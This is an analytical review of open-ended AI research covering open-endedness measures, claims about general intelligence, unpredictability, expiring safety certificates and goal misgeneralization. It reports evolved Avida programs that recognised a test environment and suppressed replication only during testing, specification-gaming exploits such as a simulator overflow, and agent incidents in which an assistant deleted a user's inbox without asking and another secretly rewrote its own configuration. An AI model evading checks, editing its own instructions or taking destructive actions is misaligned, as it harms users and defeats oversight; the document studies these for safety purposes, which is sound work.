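Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point, and they would rather study the mechanisms that produce it. Their central reason, repeated in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), is that an open-ended system eventually moves outside any model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model.

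Their own experiments used Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which parasites and their hosts evolve against each other. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) describes how they began with general measures of evolutionary activity and then designed specific measures for the innovations they found. They conclude that any open-ended system will need such specific measures.

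Hughes and colleagues disagree and consider measurement possible and important. Their definition partly answers the objection because the observer's model keeps changing as it learns. But somebody still has to choose the loss in advance, and a loss that covers only terrain height would miss a new way of walking. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) also calls for robust metrics and concrete definitions because researchers still disagree about what open-endedness is.

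The objection is strong against using any single score to settle permanently whether a system is open-ended, but much weaker against measuring a particular stretch of a run. ANNECS, for example, showed that the original POET had stopped producing new courses. A measure also can't explain its result. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that classifying a system as open-ended does not show how it became so.

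Researchers also lack agreed examples for testing their measures. Bedau recommends choosing a set of candidate systems and measures, then comparing every measure on every system. Channon has combined five methods of analysis into one procedure for detecting trends in novelty, adaptive success, diversity and complexity.

### Checking a claimed result

Someone judging a claim of open-ended progress can ask for five kinds of evidence:

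1. **A plateau test.** Plot a filtered count of new results, such as ANNECS, against computation. Fit a bounded and an unbounded curve to the first half of the run and see which better predicts the second half. A flat stretch isn't conclusive, since the hide-and-seek agents discovered box surfing after a very long plateau.
2. **Held-out levels.** Save copies of the student throughout the run and test them all on the same levels, which the teacher has never used. Sigaud and colleagues describe a strict version in which the agent first explores without any rewards or goals and then faces tasks drawn at random from the same environment. They note that this measures what the agent has learned rather than open-endedness itself.
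3. **Worst-case scores as well as averages.** A student that always solves 95 percent of the levels and never solves the other 5 percent has an average of 95 percent and a score of zero on its worst levels. If only the average rises during a run, the student may be perfecting what it could already do.
4. **A random-generation baseline.** Train another student on random levels for the same computing time and apply every measure to both systems. If the count of new results rises just as quickly for the random generator, the measure is probably counting drift.
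5. **Several long runs.** One run can succeed by luck, and a short comparison can miss the limit that matters. If Wang and colleagues had stopped their experiment at 10,000 iterations, the original POET would have looked about as open-ended as its successor.

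## Judging the claim that open-endedness leads to general intelligence

People who say that open-endedness leads to general intelligence may be making any of three claims:

- Any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended.
- Building an open-ended system is a workable route to general intelligence.
- It is the best route, meaning that it would get there sooner or produce a better system than the alternatives.

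Evidence for one of these claims can be evidence against another. If a model trained only on human writing kept making discoveries without end, that would fit the claim that superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, but it would count against the claim that open-ended training is the best way to get there.

### Whether a superhuman system must keep discovering

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman intelligence must be capable of open-ended invention. By definition, such an intelligence can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. People gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, both individually and as societies, so a system that surpasses them in every area must be able to invent in this way too.

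The conclusion follows if the range of tasks includes making discoveries, because a system that ran out of new ideas while human scientists kept having them would be worse than people at science. But the conclusion then depends mostly on which tasks the definition includes. If the tasks are only translating, diagnosing illness and writing software to order, a system could beat every person at all of them without finding a problem of its own.

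The choice of observer causes another difficulty. Under the formal definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it. An AI mathematician whose proofs were too advanced for anyone to understand would fail the test with human observers. The claim that every superhuman intelligence is open-ended therefore requires an observer more capable than people. The definition allows this observer to be another AI system or the system itself.

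The argument so far concerns what a finished system can do. Hughes and colleagues argue separately that training a system on a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough. The dataset would need many clear examples of discovery in progress, but people seldom keep a full record of how ideas develop. A system that makes discoveries also has to adapt to what it has already produced and to what its observers now know. Hughes and colleagues don't rule out a sufficient dataset, but they think nobody is likely to be able to collect one efficiently in advance. Experiments could prove this prediction wrong.

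### Exploring the space of training data

Jiang and colleagues make a stronger claim about general intelligence. They avoid an absolute definition and compare models on a set of tasks. Model A is more general than model B if A passes more tasks and does at least as well as B on the other tasks that B passes. An "increasingly general intelligence" is a system that keeps improving in this sense, and they treat building one as the same goal as building a general intelligence. They then reason as follows:

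1. An agent that keeps its old solutions and goes on finding new challenges should gain a broad range of abilities.
2. An agent that explores less thoroughly should not be expected to gain more.
3. Increasingly general intelligence therefore arises if and only if open-ended exploration drives it.

The "only if" part is reasonable for a system that has to improve forever, since it would eventually learn all it could from any fixed dataset or simulator. But human-level ability is a finite target, and finite data might be enough to reach it. The argument rules this out only by equating general intelligence with endless improvement.

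The "if" part assumes that exploration will reach the tasks people care about and that the learner can master them. But an agent could solve new mazes forever without learning to read. Jiang and colleagues also say that an increasingly general intelligence will eventually overtake any agent that is not increasingly general. Under their rule, though, the maze agent would never be more general than an agent that can read, no matter how many mazes it solved.

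They try to prevent this by changing what the search looks for. The system should choose the environment with the highest value of

learning potential + α × (distance from environments already found) − β × (distance from example tasks)

where α and β are positive weights. People supply the example tasks, and the last term, called grounding, keeps the search close to them. Without it, the search would mostly produce broken programs, or working ones unrelated to any problem people have. Grounding could lead the maze agent towards reading, but only because somebody had put reading among the examples. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no specific method for carrying out this search effectively, so the argument assumes the hardest part of a workable route.

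Their argument that a system should choose its own data is more convincing. Suppose a virtual shopping assistant finds good deals on Amazon. It visits the site more often, collects more data there and becomes better at using it, until it never looks anywhere else. Retraining on its own experience strengthens the habit, even if other shops are cheaper. The remedy is to seek out data on which the assistant does badly. This is a good reason to let a system's weaknesses guide data collection, but a system can do that without generating new problems forever.

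### AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, compares two ways of building general AI. In the manual approach, researchers invent dozens or hundreds of components, such as kinds of memory and methods of exploration, and then work out how to combine them. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would learn as much of this as possible automatically. It has three pillars:

- searching for network architectures;
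- learning the learning algorithms themselves, as in the meta-reinforcement learning that produced AdA;
- generating effective learning environments.

Clune considers the third pillar the hardest and least studied, and describes POET as a first step.

One of his arguments comes from the history of machine learning. Computer vision researchers designed image features by hand until about 2012, when networks that learned their own features outperformed systems that used hand-designed ones. This history supports learned systems over hand-built ones, but it supports training on human text just as much as training on self-generated environments.

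His other main argument is that evolution, an unintelligent process, produced the human mind. This shows that such a process can succeed but not how often it would, since anyone asking the question must come from a planet where it did.

An AI-GA need not be open-ended. Clune notes that somebody could give one the goal of passing the Turing test, and it would stop once it succeeded. Conversely, an open-ended system might generate new music forever and never become generally intelligent. He prefers open-ended search because a distant goal provides no guidance at first. For example, breeding bacteria for high IQ scores would fail because every bacterium would score zero. This objection to distant goals is much weaker for a pretrained language model, which already gets partial scores on many difficult tests.

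The plan also needs a reward for the environment generator, and Clune says he doesn't know what it should be. He suggests favouring environments that agents trained elsewhere learn faster than agents starting from scratch do. He thinks AI-GAs are more likely than the manual approach to produce general AI first, but says he is highly uncertain.

### Cost, content and specialization

An obvious objection is that evolution needed a planet and billions of years. Clune accepts that evolution used an enormous amount of computation, but replies that researchers can reproduce what mattered with several orders of magnitude less. He doesn't estimate how much evolution used or how much researchers would still need. ACCEL is a small example of such a reduction, since it used much less computation than POET, but POET had already shown that such walker courses could be solved.

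Simulated worlds also run out of content, which limits both AdA and POET. Clune proposes letting neural networks generate the environments, because they can in principle represent any environment. In an early test, a network generated training images, and a student network learned to recognize handwritten digits from them four times faster than from real ones. However, the generator had only this one fixed goal, so it didn't have to select which tasks were worth teaching. Clune also acknowledges that a space containing every possible environment may be too large to search.

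Hughes and colleagues suggest using the internet as an environment. It would keep supplying new content, but mainly because people keep producing it.

POET's agents remained specialists, and most products of evolution are specialists too. Clune suggests rewarding agents for solving as many kinds of environment as possible. XLand's single agent shows that specialization can be avoided. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, cites better performance on unfamiliar tasks as a reason to think open-ended training is promising. But an agent can be a generalist within one simulator, as XLand's was, and still be far from general intelligence.

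### Pretraining got there first

The strongest evidence against open-endedness as the best route to general intelligence is that pretraining on human data produced broad ability first. A language model can summarize a contract, translate a recipe and explain a proof, and no system that started without human data has come close to that range.

It is hard to say whether this contradicts Clune's prediction. Pretraining depends on architectures that people designed, as in his manual approach, but it learns nearly everything else. Clune wrote that if a few simple components were enough, the result would resemble an AI-GA and support the idea. By that standard, almost any successful learning system would support it, including those that never generate an environment.

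Supporters reply that open-ended search and foundation models complement each other. Hughes and colleagues argue that a foundation model can propose sensible variations and judge what people would find interesting, while open-ended search can take the model beyond its training data. In OMNI and Dreaming in Code, language models made the search for useful tasks more efficient, which supports the first of these claims. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) likewise argues that foundation models should move on from solving problems that people specify and help create new ones.

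This reply is persuasive, but it changes the claim. In the new version, open-ended search extends a system that already got much of its generality from people, instead of producing general intelligence from simple beginnings. Human culture is itself an open-ended process, so pretraining depends on open-endedness in the same sense that a textbook does, but this isn't evidence that developers need to build a second such process in software.

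The combined system also needs a way to check its discoveries. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes a "verifier gap" that constrains systems as they expand the range of ideas they can represent. A program can check a circle packing or a formal proof, but nobody has an equally reliable test for a new scientific concept. The paper also summarizes Genewein and colleagues' argument that, if intelligence is a kind of search, a suitable open-ended search will produce ever stronger general performance. Finding such a search is difficult, since those described so far have levelled off or stayed within limits that people set.

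### What the results of 2026 change

Two recent results from pretrained models look more like open-ended learning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on a set of unfamiliar interactive games under the Foundation's standard setup, and 99.9 percent with additional software that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The best score was about 0.5 percent when the Foundation released the test in March. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include computer-checkable proofs, but OpenAI says the others could contain errors.

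In 2024, Hughes and colleagues claimed that foundation models are not open-ended, but the claim was about models trained on a fixed dataset, so these results don't directly contradict it. They acknowledged that periodic retraining on new data complicates the claim, as does a model's ability to combine ideas in its context in new ways if something outside it checks the results. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning and connect them to tools, so the 2024 argument no longer describes the strongest systems well.

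The argument also had a weakness from the start, because knowing a dataset doesn't let a person predict everything a system can derive from it. The rules of Go are short and fixed, yet Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended. A pretrained model with a proof checker could similarly start from well-known mathematical axioms and derive results that people wouldn't predict.

Still, neither result shows that the models are open-ended. People wrote the games, and a model that has mastered them all has nothing left to learn from them. The manuscripts are a better candidate for open-endedness, but 722 results are a finite batch. To apply the definition, researchers would have to test whether later results keep surprising mathematicians and whether studying the earlier results helps predict the later ones.

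Hughes and colleagues also predicted that foundation models would soon stop improving if developers only scaled up training on passively collected data. The new scores can't settle this either, because these systems were also trained in other ways.

The scores also don't measure how much generated environments contributed, since a model could reach them by practising on tasks written by people, by other models, or by both. Absolute Zero showed that problems a model sets for itself can help, but its models had at most 14 billion parameters. A developer could measure the contribution by training two copies of a large model with the same total computation for each, one on a fixed collection of human-written tasks and the other on tasks generated during training.

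### Whether open-ended search organizes knowledge better

Even if pretraining is the faster route, open-ended training might produce a better system. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can behave identically while one is much better organized inside. They compared the Picbreeder network that draws a skull with a network trained to draw the same skull by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error.

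They first rearranged the Picbreeder network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the colour of every pixel. The two pictures looked the same. Because each network takes a position in the picture as its input, the researchers could also draw the response of every internal neuron as an image.

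In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. Separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opened or closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the SGD network, the internal images were an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the final output. Changing a weight distorted the whole skull. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same kind of disorder in a network trained to copy a Picbreeder butterfly. The network's internal patterns don't follow the butterfly's main structures.

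Kumar and colleagues call the disorganized kind a fractured entangled representation. The network stores one idea in several unconnected pieces (fractured), such as separate rules for the left and right halves of a face, and changing one feature also disturbs others (entangled). The opposite is a unified factored representation, where the network stores each idea once and can change it independently. They hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured representations, which make it harder for the network to generalize, create and keep learning.

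*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* attributes much of the difference between the evolved skull network and the one trained by SGD to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so every later feature could build on that symmetry. The SGD network was trained directly on the finished picture, so nothing pushed it to learn symmetry first. A language model that sees arithmetic and calculus at the same time might similarly learn a separate version of arithmetic for use in calculus.

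Large models show some hints of this. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. It may have one unified way of adding, or it may have been trained on enough examples to hide the separate ones. Wrong answers alone can't distinguish these explanations, so they are weak evidence about how large models organize knowledge.

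The skull experiment is striking but has several limits:

- **A single picture.** The SGD network never saw a second skull, so nothing in its training encouraged it to separate the mouth from the eyes. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls but have not done so.
- **Several differences at once.** Picbreeder had no target, but it also grew its networks from small beginnings and relied on people to choose the pictures. People tend to like symmetry, so the users' taste may explain part of the result.
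- **Conventional training only.** Kumar and colleagues don't claim that SGD must produce fractured representations. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-structured solutions, though only for a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns.

Two other experiments help separate the possible causes. The networks that Woolley and Stanley evolved towards fixed images also started small but still became bloated, so gradual growth isn't enough to keep a network compact. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* examined a skull image bred by vision-language models. Changing the network's weights usually still left a recognizable skull, but no single weight neatly controlled the eyes or mouth. This suggests that having no target helps and that human choices help further, although the skulls differed and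 the comparison with SGD also involved a different algorithm.

It is also unclear how much a network's better organization helps with later learning. Clune reports that networks found by novelty search were more compact and produced more varied behaviour when altered, but did not adapt faster to new tasks. By contrast, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that well-organized networks are better at keeping old skills while learning new ones. The well-organized networks in that paper also come from Picbreeder, so it can't show whether other open-ended systems would produce them.

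### Results that would settle the question

The three claims need different tests:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman intelligence must be open-ended | Systems of many kinds lose their lead over human researchers whenever they stop producing results that are new and learnable | A system beats people on a broad list of tasks, including research, but soon stops producing anything new to a fixed observer |
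| Open-endedness is a workable route | A system with no human-written data or tasks gains broad abilities that nobody built into its environments | Systems with far richer environments and far more computation still level off at narrow skills |
| Open-endedness is the best route | Training on generated tasks beats training on human data and human-written tasks in several fields at the same cost | Human data and human-written tasks do as well or better at the same cost |

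To test the first claim, researchers would have to agree on the tasks and the observer in advance. Otherwise, they could dismiss any counterexample by changing the definition of superhuman. A single failure could hardly refute the second claim, because a system with a better generator or more computation might still succeed. If a pretrained system kept improving on outside tests by solving problems it had generated, that would support only a weaker version of the second claim, in which people supply the starting point.

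The third claim is the easiest to test, as long as the comparison counts all the resources each side uses. If a language model writes the tasks, the open-ended side's total should include the computation used to write them and a share of the computation used to pretrain that model.

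## Predicting what an open-ended system will produce

Engineers test an ordinary product against a list of what it should do, but nobody can write a full list for an open-ended system, because people run it to get results they haven't thought of. Wang and colleagues say of POET that they have "no way to know what it may find". Some of an open-ended system's results will therefore fall outside any checks its makers prepare in advance, and a few could be harmful.

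### From novelty to unpredictability

Sheth and colleagues argue that this unpredictability follows from the definition of open-endedness. They begin with the novelty condition, under which an observer who stops learning at time t will always find a later artifact with a higher expected loss. They then assume that a lower loss means a higher probability, as it does with log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened. Taking averages, they conclude that for every artifact T there is a later one, T′, with

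E[p(t, T)] > E[p(t, T′)]

An example is a system that makes a series of scientific discoveries. One discovery might help someone build a biological weapon, and nobody can tell at the start which one it will be or when the system will make it.

The averaging step is a mistake. Log loss and probability do move in opposite directions for a single prediction, but their averages need not:

| Artifact | Probability the observer gives it | Average log loss | Average probability |
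|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.2 every time | 1.61 | 0.2 |
| Later | 0.9 or 0.01, equally often | 2.36 | 0.455 |

The later artifact has both a higher loss and a higher average probability, because log loss heavily penalizes confident errors. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61, while 0.9 gives only 0.11. A higher average loss implies a lower geometric mean of the probabilities, which falls from 0.2 to √(0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.095. The argument can therefore be repaired by using the geometric mean, but its conclusion then covers an observer who predicts well half the time and is badly wrong the other half, which may be worse for safety than steady mild uncertainty.

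How surprising an output is does not determine whether it is harmful. If every layout of a 15-by-15 maze is equally likely, the observer gives each one a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁸, yet knows for certain that the next maze will contain no doors. A program that deletes the same folder every night is very easy to predict but can still do harm. The informal worry is still reasonable, because when nobody knows which features of future results will matter for safety, a system that keeps producing results its observer did not expect needs repeated checks.

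Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a separate argument that applies to any system smarter than people, open-ended or not. If a person could predict all of the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter. The argument rules out only precise and consistent prediction of individual actions. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance, and that outcomes may be easier to predict than actions. For example, the developers of the chess program Deep Blue could not say which moves it would make, but they expected it to try to win.

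### How far ahead an observer can see

Sheth and colleagues use only half of the definition in their argument. The other half, learnability, requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given later artifact. The practical questions are how far ahead the observer can predict and whether the observer learns as fast as the system changes.

The definition doesn't settle that. Over a run of five artifacts, both of these made-up systems satisfy both conditions:

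| Artifacts seen so far | System A: loss on the next artifact | System B: loss on the next artifact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |

In system A, an observer's loss on artifact T after seeing t artifacts is 2T − t + 1, and in system B it is T − 2t + 4. Both formulas increase with T and decrease with t, as the definition requires. But as the observer sees more artifacts, its loss on the next one rises in system A, even though each artifact helps, and falls in system B. Someone supervising a system would want to know which of the two it resembles, and could find out by recording the loss on each new artifact.

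### Safety certificates that expire

Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety can't be a property that somebody verifies once, at deployment. If h(A) is the harm that a future artifact A would do, its estimated risk at time t is

R(t, A) = E[h(A) | what the observer knows at t]

and the artifact counts as acceptably safe if this is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails, in their account, if an artifact A passes but a later one, A′, doesn't:

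R(t, A) ≤ ε and R(t, A′) > ε

Both estimates date from the same time t, so the formula describes a danger that the observer could already have foreseen. Suppose ε is 0.05 and an assessor makes these estimates:

| Case | Week 1 estimate for week 2 | Week 1 estimate for week 10 | Week 9 estimate for week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen danger | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Unforeseen danger | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

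The formula covers the first row, where the assessor can issue a certificate that ends before week 10. It does not cover the second row, which is more worrying and fits Sheth and colleagues' discussion better. To include that case, the condition would have to compare an estimate made at t with a later estimate for the same artifact. No certificate issued in week 1 can rule it out, and an expiry date only limits how long people rely on the mistaken estimate.

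Sheth and colleagues use the same formula for alignment with human values, replacing harm with a measure of misalignment. They acknowledge that these failures don't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because neither condition refers to human values. The formulas therefore describe how a certificate could fail without showing that it will.

A calendar date may also be a poor expiry for a certificate, because a system that doubles its speed produces twice as many artifacts before that date. It makes more sense to certify a number of artifacts, and to end the certificate early if the observer's prediction loss rises well above its level during the assessment.

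### Surprises in digital evolution

The best-known evidence that such systems surprise their makers comes from Lehman and colleagues, who asked researchers in digital evolution for first-hand accounts. They received 90 submissions and published 32, sorted into four groups:

| Kind of surprise | Example |
|---|---|
| The score rewards the wrong thing | Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds. They evolved into tall towers that fell over. |
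| The software has a flaw | A controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier produced a force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. |
| A valid solution exceeds expectations | Researchers searched for gaits in which a six-legged robot's feet never touched the ground, and expected to find none. The robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. |
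| The result resembles biology | A quirk in the copying loop of some Avida programs made them duplicate their entire genome. |

Another case bears directly on safety certificates. Charles Ofria wanted to stop Avida's programs from evolving faster replication, so he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognize them and stop replicating during the test. When Ofria randomized the inputs, some programs performed their replication-boosting tasks only part of the time, so they had a fair chance of passing the test and replicating quickly afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the real environment.

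These programs evaded Ofria's test without any intention to deceive. The test deleted the fast replicators it detected, so the only ones left were those it missed. Any check applied repeatedly during a system's search can have this effect.

The collection can't show how often surprises happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking cases. They suggest surveying researchers to measure the frequency. They also warn that hindsight makes a falling tower look obvious once somebody has described it.

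Most of the cases involve a fixed score, which weakens a contrast that Sheth and colleagues draw. They say that a fixed reward makes ordinary reinforcement learning more predictable, since high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. But a fixed objective helps people predict only the outcome it measures, not how the system will achieve it. Sims's towers did get high scores, as anyone would have predicted, but nobody could have worked out from the score how they would do it.

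### What changes between repeated runs

Repeated runs show which results are typical. In the Avida experiments on complex functions, the hardest function evolved in about half of the populations. Each of these populations evolved it differently, using between 17 and 43 instructions, and in two cases the path included a mutation that halved the program's fitness. A researcher could predict from these results that a new population has a roughly even chance of evolving the function, but not which program it would evolve.

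Scores can also vary less between runs than the outputs being scored. *M⋆* (2026) describes a system that evolves memory programs for language-model agents. In five 20-iteration runs on each of three benchmarks, the standard deviation of the scores was at most 10 percent of the mean, and 14 of the 15 runs beat the strongest fixed alternative. This is good evidence that another run of that length would score about as well. It doesn't show that the runs produced similar programs, or that scores would vary as little in longer runs.

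Some of the variation comes from a run's history. In experiments with Aevol, another evolution simulator, researchers bred populations that secreted a molecule that helped their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. When the researchers increased this fitness penalty, most populations soon lost the genes for the molecule. A few kept them, and they consistently did so again when the researchers repeated the higher-penalty stage many times from the same starting population. In those populations the genes often overlapped with essential ones, so a mutation could seldom remove one without damaging the other. Restarting a run from a saved state can therefore show that an outcome is nearly settled, even when nobody yet knows why.

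*Habitats* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve agents' reward functions, reports results from three runs and publishes their random seeds. But the researchers gave no seed to the Gemini model that writes the reward functions, so repeating a run with the same seed may not reproduce its results exactly. Saving every reply from the model would let someone replay the original run, but it wouldn't let them test what caused a result, because changing one early step alters the later prompts, which then need new replies. Sheth and colleagues similarly argue that the effects of a small change accumulate until nobody can separate them from the rest of the run.

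### Forecasting which skills appear

Hughes and colleagues argue that people can partly anticipate AdA's skills, and predict that its novelty would almost certainly run out with ten times more computation. These are reasonable inferences from the training curves, but neither is a recorded forecast that somebody later checked. To test such predictions properly, researchers could save the agent partway through training, ask people or a model which held-out tasks it will solve by a given date, and score the answers.

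Even an observer who passed that test could miss an important weakness. Hughes and colleagues note that open-ended systems need not explore their whole problem space. Researchers searched for ways to beat Go programs built like AlphaZero and found winning strategies that amateurs can learn. Someone could have followed such a program's progress closely and predicted its play against strong opponents well without suspecting that it had this weakness.

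### Incidents with deployed agents

Sheth and colleagues say that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, but that some current agents show early signs of the same problems. Several of their examples involve OpenClaw, an AI assistant that acts on a user's behalf:

- **Deleted email.** An agent began deleting a user's inbox after it ran short of working memory and dropped an instruction to ask first. The user couldn't stop it remotely.
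- **Self-edited settings.** An agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. The change in its behaviour went unnoticed for two weeks.
- **Insecure add-ons.** A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in a community collection of more than 5,400 OpenClaw skills.

The first case is a memory failure in an assistant doing an ordinary task. It involved no search for novelty, and a test with a long enough inbox might have exposed the fault. The second is closest to the argument about certificates, because an approval given before the edits would not cover the agent afterwards. But there is no sign that the agent kept an archive, selected among variants or produced anything increasingly new. In the third, a software collection grew faster than its security, which also happens without AI.

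Sheth and colleagues also mention drifting behaviour on MoltBook, an online community of AI agents. Agents that respond to one another resemble an autocurriculum, but drift alone is not evidence of one. Together, the incidents are good reasons to worry about agents that lose or rewrite instructions. They are weak evidence about open-ended learning, and they don't test the claim that novelty makes a system impossible to predict.

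### What a builder can forecast

| Question | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How hard will the next levels be? | Usually reliable | The pass mark keeps them within a set range of the student's current scores |
| How fast will new skills appear? | Rough, and only for the near future | The recent rate in this run and in repeated runs |
| Will the run reach a plateau? | Fairly reliable | Limits of the task space and the agent's network |
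| When will it reach one? | Weak | Earlier runs of the same system, if there are any |
| How often will a known skill or flaw appear? | Reliable with enough runs | Its frequency in repeated runs |
| Which new strategy will appear? | Not possible in detail | – |
| Which unknown flaw will agents exploit? | Not possible, but expect at least one | – |

Predicting that a run will plateau is easier than predicting when. Wang and colleagues, for example, expect Enhanced POET to run out of new courses eventually, but they don't say when.

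Showing that agents rarely exploit a particular flaw can take a great many runs. If they don't exploit it in any of five runs, the true rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent takes 59 runs without the exploit. If each run used as much compute as Enhanced POET, that would take almost 13 million core-hours, and the result would cover only flaws that somebody had thought to look for.

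## Steering an open-ended system

An open-ended system's results are hard to predict, so the people who run it need ways to steer it during the search. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. It compares two societies that want to develop the same technology. In the first, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including discoveries that make weapons easier to build. In the second, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another, which probably slows progress badly.

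Open-ended search is hard to steer because stepping stones, the intermediate results that make later ones possible, seldom resemble what they lead to. A rule that excludes a risky result may also block the only route to a valuable one, and nobody can tell beforehand which exclusions will do this.

### How a search departs from its designer's intentions

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things:

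- The **ideal objective** is what the experimenter wants, including that nobody gets hurt.
- The **explicit incentives** are what the algorithm actually selects for.
- The **agent incentives** are what the resulting agents act to obtain.

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the objective, such as accuracy for a program that sorts pictures. The designer of an open-ended search instead guesses which incentive will make the search creative, and has only indirect influence, like someone who regulates an economy.

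An agent's incentives can also differ from those of the search that produced it. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, but people want sugar, which helped their ancestors survive and now makes many people ill. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that such a gap can also be good, because art, justice and most other things people value came from pursuing more than reproduction. A designer might therefore want agents that go beyond the search's incentives. But evolution helped shape the values by which people judge its results, so this example is weak evidence that another search would produce agents whose values people would welcome.

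Their research questions include:

- If researchers copy a run partway through and continue the copies with different random seeds, how far do the results diverge?
- Can a program learn which incentives will make a search produce a fully specified result?
- Can automatic tools explain a neural network whose design no person chose?
- Can a search find good solutions without ever testing a catastrophic one?

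They offer few confident recommendations, and their historical examples are mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest damaged the wildlife and did not affect the pest.

### Minimax regret and the intended goal

An agent shows goal misgeneralization when it stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designer didn't intend. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study a simulated mouse that earns a point for reaching cheese in a maze. In nearly all training levels, the cheese is in the top left corner. In those levels, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner scores as well as one that has learned to go to the cheese.

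A level is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the unintended goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended one. Let α be the share of such levels in training and β their share in real use, with returns between 0 and 1. The corner policy is perfect on all the other training levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds an exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best average, and α is at most ε, it can stop at the corner policy, which then falls more than β × C short in use. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.5 in use.

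Minimax regret training rules this out in theory. If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has regret of at most ε under any mixture of levels. In the maze, a regret-maximizing teacher would keep placing the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

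The guarantee holds only if the teacher can create distinguishing levels and the reward is correct on them. It weakens if the teacher misses the highest-regret levels or if the agent can't see enough to avoid some regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small games. The last column gives the share of distinguishing levels that students trained on random levels needed to learn the intended goal.

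| Game | Most training levels | Test levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third game, only opening chests earns reward, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key works well when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

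The researchers compared random levels with robust PLR and ACCEL, the replay and editing methods described earlier. They estimated regret in two ways, using either the best return so far on each level or the true best return, which is impractical to compute in most environments.

In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods pursued the intended goal when 1 percent of levels distinguished it from the wrong one, while agents trained on random levels did not. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000. The agents that failed still did well on ordinary levels, and on test levels they collected the dish or reached the corner, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than nothing.

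The regret-based methods trained for the same number of steps but used about three times as much simulation, because scoring levels also requires playing them. The extra simulation doesn't explain the whole advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, when distinguishing levels were very rare, 1.5 billion steps on random levels still gave worse results than most regret-based methods did after 200 million training steps.

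Regret-based training failed in two main situations. The first was when distinguishing levels were so rare that most methods had too few to work with. The second was when the regret estimate was too low, as in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than training on random levels. Suppose an agent could open three chests on a level but has never opened more than one. Its best and latest returns are both 1, so the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is about 2. ACCEL then fills its archive with other levels.

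A better estimate, such as MNA, might help, but Mead and colleagues measured success rates and not which goal the student had learned.

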